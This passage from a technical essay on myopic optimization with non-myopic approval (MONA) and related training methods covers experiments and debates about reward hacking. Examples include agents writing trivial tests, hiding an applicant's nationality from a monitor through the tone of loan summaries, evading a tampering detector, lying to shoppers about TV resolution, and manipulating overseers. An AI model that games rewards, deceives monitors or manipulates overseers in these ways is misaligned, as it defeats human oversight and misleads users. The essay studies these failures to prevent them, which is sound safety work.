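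Later critics still have this weakness. *CARE-VI* (2026) attributes their errors to random fluctuations in training and to bias from limited data and imperfect function approximation. *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (2026) describes actors that learn to exploit overestimated returns. For language models, *CAPO* (2025) warns that the policy can hack any learned reward or value model used to assign credit.

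The same selection effect applies to a human overseer, but the remedy probably carries over only partly. Taking the lower of two people's scores helps when one of them mistakenly scores a plan too high, but not when the plan looks impressive enough to fool them both.

### Two mistakes in the decision tree

Human errors can also last longer than a learned critic's. Suppose a critic values R at 7 when its true value under $H$ is 2. With a step size of one half, the estimate falls to 4.5 after the agent tries R followed by c once, and to 3.25 after the second try, which is below L's 4. An overseer who scores R at 7 may continue to do so indefinitely, and a myopic agent will keep choosing R.

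Which mistakes matter depends on whether training uses each score alone or adds them up. Suppose d exploits a recording fault and is really worth −20, and the overseer knows this. The correct advantage scores are then 0 for L, −2 for R, +2 for b, 0 for c and −22 for d. Two different mistakes have these effects:

| Overseer's mistake | Myopic agent plays | True return | Summing agent plays | True return |
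|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L, b | 6 | L, b | 6 |
| Values the state after R at 7 instead of 2 | R, c | 2 | L, b | 6 |
| Adds 100 to the score for d | L, b | 6 | R, d | −20 |

Overvaluing the state after R raises R's score from −2 to +3, so the myopic agent plays R. The summing agent doesn't, because an error in a state's value cancels out over the path, as before. If the overseer overrated only the move R and scored everything after it correctly, the error wouldn't cancel, and both agents would play R.

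Inflating d has the opposite result. The move now scores 78, so R followed by d totals 76, and the summing agent opens with R to reach it. The myopic agent still opens with L, because the inflated score doesn't count towards R. With summed scores, an inflated score of this size could outweigh thirty preparatory moves that each lose the agent 2 points, but a myopic agent wouldn't make any of them.

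Language models show the same problem when training adds up scores for steps of reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained models this way with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The models learned to produce high-scoring steps, and training collapsed almost at once. The paper instead values each step by the lowest score from that step on. In the tree, R followed by d would then be worth −2, however high the score for d, while L followed by b would be worth 0. Models trained this way did about as well at reasoning as models trained on checked answers, after 30% as many training steps. The method isn't myopic, since a bad later step still counts against earlier ones. It stops the agent from seeking out overrated steps, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid underrated ones.

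### What a myopic agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference between MONA and ordinary RL as a theorem about incentives. They draw each training method as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects, and mark which rewards count towards the action being trained. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent has an incentive to control something in such a graph exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts.

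In ordinary RL, the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, because every later reward counts and the current action affects each one through the states in between. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current action count. Both depend on the state that the action directly produces, but not on later states. A MONA agent therefore has an incentive to control that state, the immediate reward and the current approval, but no later state or reward (Theorem 3.1).

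The proof is short because the result depends mostly on which arrows the graph includes. If the overseer scored after seeing what happened, the graph would need arrows from later states to the approval, and the incentive to control those states would return. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out a policy that plans ahead for other reasons.

Even when the graph is accurate, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making the overseer believe the action will turn out well. A chatbot can do this in a single reply by telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking and accept that MONA can't prevent it. They note that asking the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it could make the problem worse. They also advise developers to make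 steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, because a whole exploit might fit inside a large step.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where they expected ordinary RL to learn an exploit. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether earlier actions got credit for later rewards.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short programming problems. It first wrote ten test cases, and another copy of the model scored whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. Nobody scored how well the tests covered the problem. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They admit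 that the instruction may have affected what the model explored and learned.

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary RL earned more recorded reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to programs that returned a fixed value. The MONA agent's program for the same problem sorted the list.

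The overseer here mistakenly gave trivial and thorough tests the same score. A myopic agent therefore has no reason to prefer trivial tests, but ordinary RL favors them because they make the next step easier. If the overseer had scored trivial tests higher, MONA would have reinforced them too.

MONA also doesn't prevent a simpler exploit in this environment. In the second step, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This exploit takes only one step, so myopic training doesn't remove the incentive for it.

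### Loan decisions and the applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the same model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Each decision earned +1 if it matched the correct label and −1 if it didn't.

The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality and relied on cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

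Across five seeds, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary RL agent scored more. The monitor gave both agents negligible penalties, averaging below 0.002 out of 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The MONA agent's results stayed the same, but the ordinary RL agent did much worse because it had been using nationality and hiding this from the monitor.

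The agent may have hidden what it was doing for reasons other than the monitor's penalty. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still concealed its use of nationality. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began. A developer who removes a penalty for suspicious reasoning therefore can't assume that the reasoning will become visible.

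The exploit also changed during training. At first, a separate model that the researchers had not trained could use the rewritten applications nearly as well as the agent could. Later the agent did clearly better, so its two steps had come to work together. MONA prevented both versions of the exploit when the approval came from the monitor, but not when it came from simulated loan decisions.

### Noise and horizon in the camera experiment

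The third environment is the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and collect the reward for a second box. The grid is four squares by four, and episodes last up to 50 steps. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the recorded reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The researchers' intended reward, which the agent never observes, assigns −1 to every box after the first.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result. Agents trained with ordinary RL exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while those trained using MONA with ideal approval exploited it in none.

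With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task well, and a longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also trained an agent without approval. It needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. Leaving out approval can therefore be safer than using very noisy approval, although it also makes the agent less capable.

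How long the horizon can safely be also depends on how hard the exploit is. In a version with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning to block the camera. In practice, developers won't know how many steps the simplest exploit takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

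There is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the exploit. The researchers trained neural networks with PPO, running ten trials with MONA and ten without it. The networks converged on pushing in one box with MONA, and on blocking the camera without it. The researchers then started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken. They plot only the best of three trials, but report that all three were similar.

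The experiments are weaker evidence of how well MONA works when a real overseer makes mistakes. The approval came from models and formulas, and the noise in the grid world was equally likely to make a state look better or worse. People's mistakes are less random, and a capable agent might find the plans that people consistently overrate.

### Whether small errors in approval are harmless

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo disagreed about such mistakes in 2020, before these experiments. Shah argued that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome optimal, but a small error in approval rarely does. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. An overseer who scored each action would not have approved of the circling, even if they hadn't foreseen it.

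Shah's broader concern was that many simple rewards give an agent a reason to seek resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Approval does so only if the overseer thinks seeking power is the right action. Alex Turner added that many separate judgements would have to go wrong in a coordinated way to produce a dangerous policy.

Ngo replied that the judgements aren't separate. An overseer who wants a capable agent has to score every action by its likely outcome, so one mistaken belief about outcomes can affect all the scores. If the overseer approves of whatever will lead to more berries, and power helps to collect berries, the overseer will approve of seeking power, just as a reward for berries would encourage it. The overseer can refuse to approve of power-seeking, but someone who notices the problem can also penalise power-seeking in a reward function.

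Ngo also described an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it contains the propaganda, which may influence the overseer. If the prediction is less detailed, the overseer may also be unable to recognise good plans that depend on details. For example, the overseer of an agent that designs rockets would have to see months in advance why a particular bolt matters.

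The decision tree shows when Shah is right and when Ngo is. Suppose the overseer believes that d is worth 10 when it is really worth −20. If the overseer judges by $Q^H$, R still scores 2, so the mistake affects only d's score, as Shah expected. If the overseer instead expects the agent to play d, R scores 10, so the mistake affects the scores of both moves, as Ngo feared.

MONA's results support Shah's side in tasks where an overseer can judge the first step without predicting the second. For example, an overseer can check that a test is correct without knowing what program the agent will write. Ngo's objection concerns tasks where useful approval depends on a long, detailed forecast, and none of MONA's three environments required one.

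By the end of the exchange, they had narrowed the dispute to whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they often can, since most everyday decisions follow habits and rules of thumb. He expected overseers with AI help to be more capable than the agents they train, but conceded that an overseer less intelligent than its agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

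### Tampering with the score

The errors discussed so far are honest mistakes by the overseer, but an agent's action can also interfere with the scoring. An agent might alter the device that records approval, or put the overseer in a generous mood. A myopic agent has an incentive to do this if the interference raises the score of the action that caused it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove this incentive.

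At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the overseer scores the other, called the query. Training updates the policy using only the query and its score. If the action the agent carries out corrupts the score, the corrupted score is assigned to whichever action was drawn as the query.

Suppose that playing R at the start of the tree also jams the scoring device, so that it adds 10 to the next score. The honest scores are 4 for L and 2 for R, and the device records the following:

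| Action carried out | Recorded if the overseer scores L | Recorded if the overseer scores R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 2 |
| R | 14 | 12 |

An ordinary approval agent receives a score only for the action it carries out. It gets 4 for L and 12 for R, so it learns to play R. With decoupled approval, an agent that plays L and R equally often receives all four scores equally often. L then averages 9 and R averages 7, the same difference of 2 as without tampering. With the step size of 0.2 from the earlier example, the average change in $\theta$ is −0.4 for ordinary approval and +0.1 for decoupled approval. The latter is the same as it would be without tampering.

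The proof is the one that shows why a baseline makes no difference. Let $k$ be the query, $\delta(s,k)$ its honest score and $c$ the corruption. Because the agent draws $k$ independently of the action that causes $c$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(k|s)}{\pi(k|s)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(k|s)}{\pi(k|s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\cdot 0$$

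This requires tampering to change every query's score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is often too strong, because some actions might raise only their own scores. Suppose playing R persuades the overseer to add 10 to R's score but leaves L's unchanged. If the agent plays R with probability $p$, R's score averages $2 + 10p$, which exceeds L's score of 4 when $p$ is above 0.2. Decoupling then protects an agent that plays R less than 20% of the time, but reinforces R in an agent that plays it more often than that.

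They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the program stores its feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent could corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. The approval came from a value network trained on the true rewards, and it included no penalty for tampering. The results, averaged over two seeds, include an agent with secure feedback for comparison:

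| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Myopic approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary RL with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

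Most of the improvement came with the switch to myopic approval. Agents trained this way moved the blocks if they came across any on the way to the apples but didn't go looking for them, just as the myopic agent in the tree would play an inflated d but not open with R to reach it. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of the agent with secure feedback, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

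The tampering detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to evade it, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge actions whose results they will never see. It also doesn't fix honest mistakes, since an overseer who overrates R will overrate it as a query too. And it doesn't help when the agent's proposal is itself the means of persuasion, because the overseer has to read a persuasive argument to score it, whereas they can score a plan to move the blocks before anyone moves them.

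## Whether the overseer predicts outcomes or observes them

An overseer who scores an action before seeing its outcome gets no correction from later rewards, unlike a trained critic. This keeps faulty rewards out of the scores but also leaves the overseer's mistakes in place. The overseer could instead wait for the outcome, but that helps only if faking a good outcome is harder for the agent than making a bad action look promising.

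### Two routes from an outcome to the policy

In the L/R tree, ordinary RL credits R with the 10 that the environment later records for d. Myopic training prevents this, but the 10 can still affect the update for R if the overseer sees it before scoring R.

Suppose the overseer waits for the episode to end and sets each action's approval to the discounted rewards that came after it. The MONA agent then trains on

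$$r^I_t + r^A_t = r_t + (\gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots) = G_t$$

This is the full return, so the supposedly myopic update is the same as REINFORCE's. An agent that plays L and R equally often, followed by b and d respectively, receives 6 for L and 10 for R. With the earlier step size of 0.2, $\theta$ changes by −0.2 on average, towards R. If the overseer instead predicts their own continuation, they give 4 for L and 2 for R, and $\theta$ changes by +0.1 on average, towards L.

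In what Richard Ngo calls semi-myopia, the training algorithm is myopic, but the overseer scores each action after watching the whole episode. An overseer can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacted, and a business idea better after someone has tried it. Rohin Shah had suggested waiting in this way, in reply to the objection that myopic training stops people from checking medium-term consequences. Ngo pointed out that if a series of actions manipulates the overseer into admiring the final state, the overseer will score every action in the series highly after watching it, and the agent will learn the manipulation as it would in ordinary RL. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions shouldn't wait that long before scoring.

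Waiting only one step is less risky. For agents that operate a computer, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent silly errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. A MONA agent already has an incentive to influence the state its action directly produces, so showing that state to the overseer doesn't give the agent a reason to influence later states.

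Watching the whole episode also gives the overseer a chance to recognise an exploit. Suppose d is really worth −20, and an overseer who sees R and d notices the exploit with probability $q$. They score R at −20 if they notice and at 10 if they don't, for an average of $10 - 30q$. This is below L's 6 when $q$ exceeds about 13%, so even an overseer who usually misses the exploit could keep the agent away from R.

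But $q$ may fall during training, because the agent gains from any version of d that is harder to notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that an agent trained to make money discovers ransomware and spreads it by email. A basic scanner of outgoing code would catch this at first. If developers then use the scanner's verdicts in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

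### Six ways to construct approval

Some options lie between pure prediction and full observation. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The last column below shows how each applies to the tree, assuming that d exploits a recording fault unknown to the overseer and that the agent plays d whenever it can.

| Construction | Where the score comes from | Score for R |
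|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseer's own plan | The overseer predicts how they would finish the task | 2 |
| 2. Predicted usefulness | The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next | 2, unless the overseer thinks of d and trusts its reward |
| 3. Stronger predictor | A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | 10 if the predictor expects d |
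| 4. Overseer finishes | The overseer completes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | 2, unless R leads the overseer to play d |
| 5. Agent finishes in a simulator | The overseer judges the simulated consequences | 10 if the simulator reproduces the fault |
| 6. Agent finishes for real | The overseer repeats the calculation of ordinary RL | 10 |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. The first construction is at least as safe, but it can reward only plans that the overseer could carry out alone. People can often tell that a plan is good even when they couldn't have devised or executed it.

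With the third construction, the agent can still learn the exploit even though nobody observes the outcome. Traders in a prediction market on the loan task might notice that the agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in its summary, and bet on a high reward. They would have no reason to mention the exploit, and the overseer would turn their forecast into approval. An accurate forecast of the recorded reward has the same effect on training as the reward. The first two constructions protect against this because the forecast goes through a person who has to see why the action would help.

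The fourth construction resembles how AggreVaTe measures an expert's cost-to-go. In the tree, the measured $Q^H$ of R equals the predicted one as long as the overseer behaves normally after R. But if R comes with a note recommending d, an overseer who takes the advice will measure 10, so the agent has a reason to write such notes.

The fifth construction gives up most of the benefit. It prevents the agent from learning to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks, but so would ordinary RL in the same simulator. The sixth, which is the calculation at the start of this section, offers no protection. The ranking assumes perfect optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to later work.

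### A frozen model in the loan experiment

They did test one case close to the fourth construction. In the loan task, an agent rewrites an application without the nationality and then decides on it. They gave each rewrite to a frozen copy of a language model, which made the loan decision, and approval for the rewrite depended on whether that decision matched the label. Because this model never changes, the agent cannot develop a private code with its later self, which might seem to remove the problem.

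The exploit still came back, because the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary and the frozen model responded to that tone. Changing only the nationality in an application changed the decisions, but this did not happen when approval came from a language model that rated the summary directly.

A transcript from ordinary RL shows how subtle such a signal can be. A Welsh teacher, whose application was labeled for approval, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, labeled for rejection, it wrote that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentions nationality, and a human decision-maker might well react to the difference in tone too.

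The labels contributed to this result as much as the rollouts did. Nationality predicted the labels perfectly, so a frozen model influenced by nationality made more decisions that counted as correct. With fair labels, the same procedure would have given the agent no incentive to hide anything. The experiment involves only one two-step task, but it clearly shows an outcome influencing the policy through approval while the training algorithm stayed myopic.

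### Graders trained on rollouts

Developers often use this route on purpose when they train language models to reason. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, grades each step of a mathematical solution without human raters. A model finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. With $K$ completions, the step's grade can be the share that succeed:

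$$\hat Q^\mu(s,a) = \frac{\text{number of correct completions}}{K}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that writes the completions, so the grade estimates an action value under $\mu$. A second network learns to predict these grades and can then score new steps without completions. If 6 of 8 completions started after a step succeed, and 4 of 8 started before it succeed, the grade is 0.75 and the estimated advantage is 0.25. The process advantage verifiers of Setlur and colleagues predict this advantage. The frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic* also learned its values from outcomes.

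Such a grader gets its values the way an ordinary critic does, except that it has stopped learning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude such graders from MONA, even though they score each step before the solution is finished, as an approving overseer would. In mathematics the exclusion may have large drawbacks and little benefit, since a checked answer is hard to fake. The risk grows when the check is weak. If a program accepted any answer in the right format, steps that led to well-formatted guesses would get high grades based on the completions, and the grader would carry this fault into every solution it scored.

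Recent methods for training agents also depend on what happens after the action. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts them into those that use rewards (as GRPO does), those that use later feedback to build a better-informed teacher for the agent to copy, and those that combine the two. It objects that none of these signals shows whether the agent could have anticipated the result.

Whether the overseer predicts or observes outcomes matters most for rare disasters. In Christiano's bridge example, each crossing carries a 1% risk of collapse, and an overseer who predicts outcomes can object before the first one. An overseer who waits to observe them sees only evidence in favour of driving until the bridge collapses, and there is a 37% chance that the first hundred crossings all go well.

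### Learned approval in the camera experiment

Approval may have to come from a trained model. Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a first attempt to test whether such a model can learn from past outcomes without teaching the agent to exploit them. The exploit rates quoted earlier from that paper come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published comparison without a new full-length training run.

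Heath's own contribution was to replace the ideal approval with two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to an episode of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belongs to an episode in which the agent exploits the camera. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, PPO trained the agent for 1,536 steps with a horizon of one, using classifiers fitted to 512 examples:

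| Training | Exploits the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did neither in about 88% of episodes. The zero in the last row is hard to interpret because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few opportunities to cheat. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the exploit back.

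The classifiers were also trained on labels that distinguished exploits from intended behaviour. Such labels are possible in a grid world, where everyone knows what the exploit looks like, but a real overseer would lack them because MONA is meant for exploits that nobody can label.

### The case for hindsight

One weakness of prediction is that an agent can influence what people expect. Raters in RLHF usually judge a reply right after reading it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that such judgments may mislead when the consequences come later or depend on facts that emerge only when someone acts on the advice. *Future-as-Label* (2026) points out that a language model judging a prediction from what the predictor already knew adds no new evidence and can pass on its own biases, whereas the event's outcome supplies information that nobody had when the prediction was made.

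Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, work out what this means for a chatbot that advises shoppers. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ the beliefs about the world that go with it, and $U(s,z)$ how well things will turn out if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on those beliefs. An immediate rating and a rating with hindsight then measure

$$\text{foresight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot|z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

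where $P$ comes from a separate model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can change $z$ in both cases. With hindsight, this only affects what the user decides to do. With foresight, it also changes how good the user expects the result to be.

For example, suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1 to them, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a model has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, they expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the chatbot answers honestly, they buy nothing and get 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie, while ratings given after the purchase punish it with −1.

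Liang and colleagues call their remedy hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a world model simulates whether the product meets the user's needs. An evaluator compares the conversations only after this simulation. In their main tests, a large language model filled all three roles. After PPO training on immediate feedback, a Llama-2 chatbot with 7 billion parameters had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value to its users was −0.71. With hindsight simulation, the rating fell to 0.41 and the true value rose to +0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller, less accurate model simulated the outcomes, the true value was still +0.12.

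They then tested chatbots based on Llama-3 with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the stated requirements:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

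People liked both chatbots about equally until they saw what they had bought. This is strong evidence that a chatbot trained on predicted satisfaction can mislead real people. It is weaker evidence about human overseers, because a language model supplied all the training feedback, and an expert who checked the product table would not have believed the claim about 8K.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight becomes accurate as the overseer watches for longer. If rewards range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, then after $N$ steps the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most

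$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes, though, that the overseer observes the user's true rewards. That assumption is reasonable for a television whose resolution anyone can look up, but Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid it.

The decision tree can reproduce both failures. In the first row below, d isn't available, and a persuasive message makes the overseer value R at 7 when it is worth 2. In the second row, d records 10 and is really worth −20, and the overseer fails to notice the fault:

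| Problem | True return if the overseer predicts | True return if the overseer observes |
|---|---|---|
| R looks better than it is | 2 (R, c) | 6 (L, b) |
| R leads to a faulty reward | 6 (L, b) | −20 (R, d) |

Farquhar and colleagues accept the first problem but argue against using hindsight to fix it. Hindsight reduces single-step exploits, such as flattery and false promises, but it also lets outcomes affect training again, which makes multi-step exploits possible. They would rather have the overseer only predict outcomes and reduce single-step exploits with scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided. They think this will be safer for future systems that far surpass people.

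No experiment has compared the two approaches on a task that contains both problems. The loan result supports the reply, but its labels were faulty by design, and the shopping results come from a task with a reliable outcome. The reply also depends on scalable oversight working well enough to make predictions hard to manipulate. Hindsight looks better for a shopping assistant, where the outcome is quick to check and lies are the main danger.

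### What prediction costs in capability

An overseer who relies on prediction also discourages good actions whose value they fail to foresee, as they would have done with AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go, this doesn't improve safety, because the rules determine who wins and so there is no faulty reward to exploit.

Ngo considers relying on prediction a severe handicap. To train a competent agent, the overseer has to foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use, and may therefore have to be much more intelligent than the agent. In ordinary RL, the overseer only has to recognise a good result. Ngo estimates that having to understand the merits of each move in advance would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Simulated practice also takes few resources, so waiting for results is often only a minor drawback.

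Ngo concedes that plans lasting decades need predictions in any case, since nobody can wait that long to train an agent. Shah builds on this point, arguing that people should forecast the long-term effects, with whatever help the agent can give, until we can trust it to pursue what people want.

Shah proposes to overcome the handicap by making the overseer more capable than the agent. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the AI system. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the judge and one debater together oversee the other. The combined overseer is too slow to do the agent's job but can train a fast agent to do it. The agent can then find ideas that are new to everyone, as long as the overseer would have found them given enough time. Shah concedes that this doesn't help anyone who wants an agent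 to surpass its overseer.

AlphaGo offers mixed support for this answer. It chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, which is a kind of amplified judgment, and the search identified Move 37 as a good move. But the search relied on estimates of who was winning, which AlphaGo had learned from the observed outcomes of a great many games against itself. Ngo also asks why an amplified overseer should give approval at all, when it could give rewards and revise its earlier judgments as results come in. That would make evaluation easier and more accurate, and the only reason not to do it is the danger of faulty outcomes.

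Farquhar and colleagues treat the choice between predicting and observing outcomes as a trade-off. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix those systems' exploits. They recommended better monitoring first, except for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. The case for prediction therefore gets stronger as agents get better at hiding what they do, but the outcomes of those agents' actions are also the hardest for people to predict.

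### When the forecast contains the manipulation

Ngo argues, using the example of an agent writing a novel, that prediction doesn't even provide the safety it is supposed to. If the overseer predicts the propaganda the agent plans to put in the book and is swayed by it, they give a harmless first paragraph a higher score, and training reinforces the agent's plan to manipulate them.

The overseer might try to predict only that there will be propaganda, without reading it. Ngo replies that the propaganda could help the book sell, so the overseer has to read it to judge its effect. A less detailed prediction would be both safe and useful only if manipulation required more detail than ordinary planning. Ngo doubts that it does, because one wrong bolt can make a rocket fail, while a persuasive text usually remains persuasive after some rewording.

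The argument's strength depends on which construction the overseer uses. In the first, the overseer forecasts how they would finish the novel themselves. That forecast contains no propaganda unless the overseer would have written some, so the argument fails. But the overseer also gives a paragraph no credit for setting up a twist that only the agent could make work.

With the second, the overseer considers what the agent might write but never sees it. People can easily imagine that a book might contain propaganda without inventing propaganda that persuades them, so the manipulation is much weaker. If the overseer instead runs a copy of the agent to write the remaining chapters, as in the fifth construction, Ngo's argument applies in full. Ngo admits that this stretches the meaning of myopia, and Farquhar and colleagues would agree that it gives up most of MONA's protection.

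The rocket bolt example is harder to dismiss, because an overseer who can't foresee the finished rocket may well reject the right bolt. The agent could explain why the bolt will matter, which Farquhar and colleagues allow. But the agent could also use an explanation to raise the overseer's expectations, as the chatbot did with its televisions, and an overseer who never sees the rocket fly can't find out whether the explanation was accurate or only raised their expectations.

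## Whether an agent trained on approval still plans ahead

Myopic training is a rule for updating a policy. It doesn't determine what the policy computes before it picks an action, so an agent trained only on single-step scores may still think many steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn by predicting one token at a time yet produce coherent paragraphs. The safety arguments for approval mostly concern what training rewards, but once training stops, the agent's behaviour depends on how it reasons.

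### Why far-sighted approval rewards planning

Ngo argues by comparing two agents. One learns by ordinary RL from a reward function, and the other myopically from approval that equals $Q^*$ for the same rewards. Both do best by choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$. To find that action in an unfamiliar state, both must predict what each action will lead to. Any reasoning that helps the first agent therefore helps the second, so myopic training doesn't select against planning.

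An agent that only ever sees the L/R tree can memorise six scores and needn't plan. But suppose each episode brings a new tree with different rewards at the ends of the branches. To predict that the overseer will give L a 4 and R a 2, the agent now has to work out that the overseer would follow L with a and R with c, and then look up those rewards. It thus learns to look two moves ahead from scores for single moves. The second move it considers is the one the overseer would make if the scores are $Q^H$, and the best one available if they are $Q^*$.

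A single step can also contain a lot of thinking. Ngo defines myopia by time in the outside world, so two AI systems can exchange many arguments before a judge's verdict and still count as myopically trained. A language model may also write pages of reasoning before it acts. If one approval score covers both the reasoning and the action, training within that step is ordinary RL. It credits the first sentence with the final action's score, so it reinforces a plan made on the first page if the resulting action scores well.

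The overseer could also score the agent's reasoning and penalize plans to manipulate people. Ngo thinks this could discourage bad plans, but says that training a competent agent also requires feedback on which actions work. Later evidence would also help the overseer judge plans. For example, if an agent changes its plan sharply when the overseer starts paying attention, the original plan was probably manipulative.

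Rohin Shah agrees that myopic training needn't produce myopic reasoning, and he doesn't think it is particularly likely to do so in generally intelligent systems. He defends myopic training because he expects small errors in approval to do little harm, but he limits this claim to what the training signal rewards (outer alignment), which is a separate problem from whether the trained agent pursues what the signal rewards (inner alignment). If an agent becomes more capable than its overseer, Shah expects myopic training to be little or no better than ordinary RL at making the agent generalise as intended.

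### Imitating the overseer instead

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thinks imitation avoids part of Ngo's argument. With imitation, the overseer produces their own answer, and training measures only how far the agent's answer is from it. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own answer, but never judges what the agent's answer would lead to.

Suppose the agent in the tree can attach a note to R that persuades the overseer to score it at 7. Approval training then reinforces R. Imitation training doesn't reinforce R, because the overseer would have played L without a note. But an agent trained by imitation also copies the overseer's a and never learns the better move b.

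Hubinger hopes that the trained model's only goal will be to make its own output match the overseer's as closely as possible. Such a model could still do well at long tasks, because the overseer it copies plans ahead. A model whose goal was to minimise its total error over many episodes could instead gain by giving simpler answers that made its later work easier.

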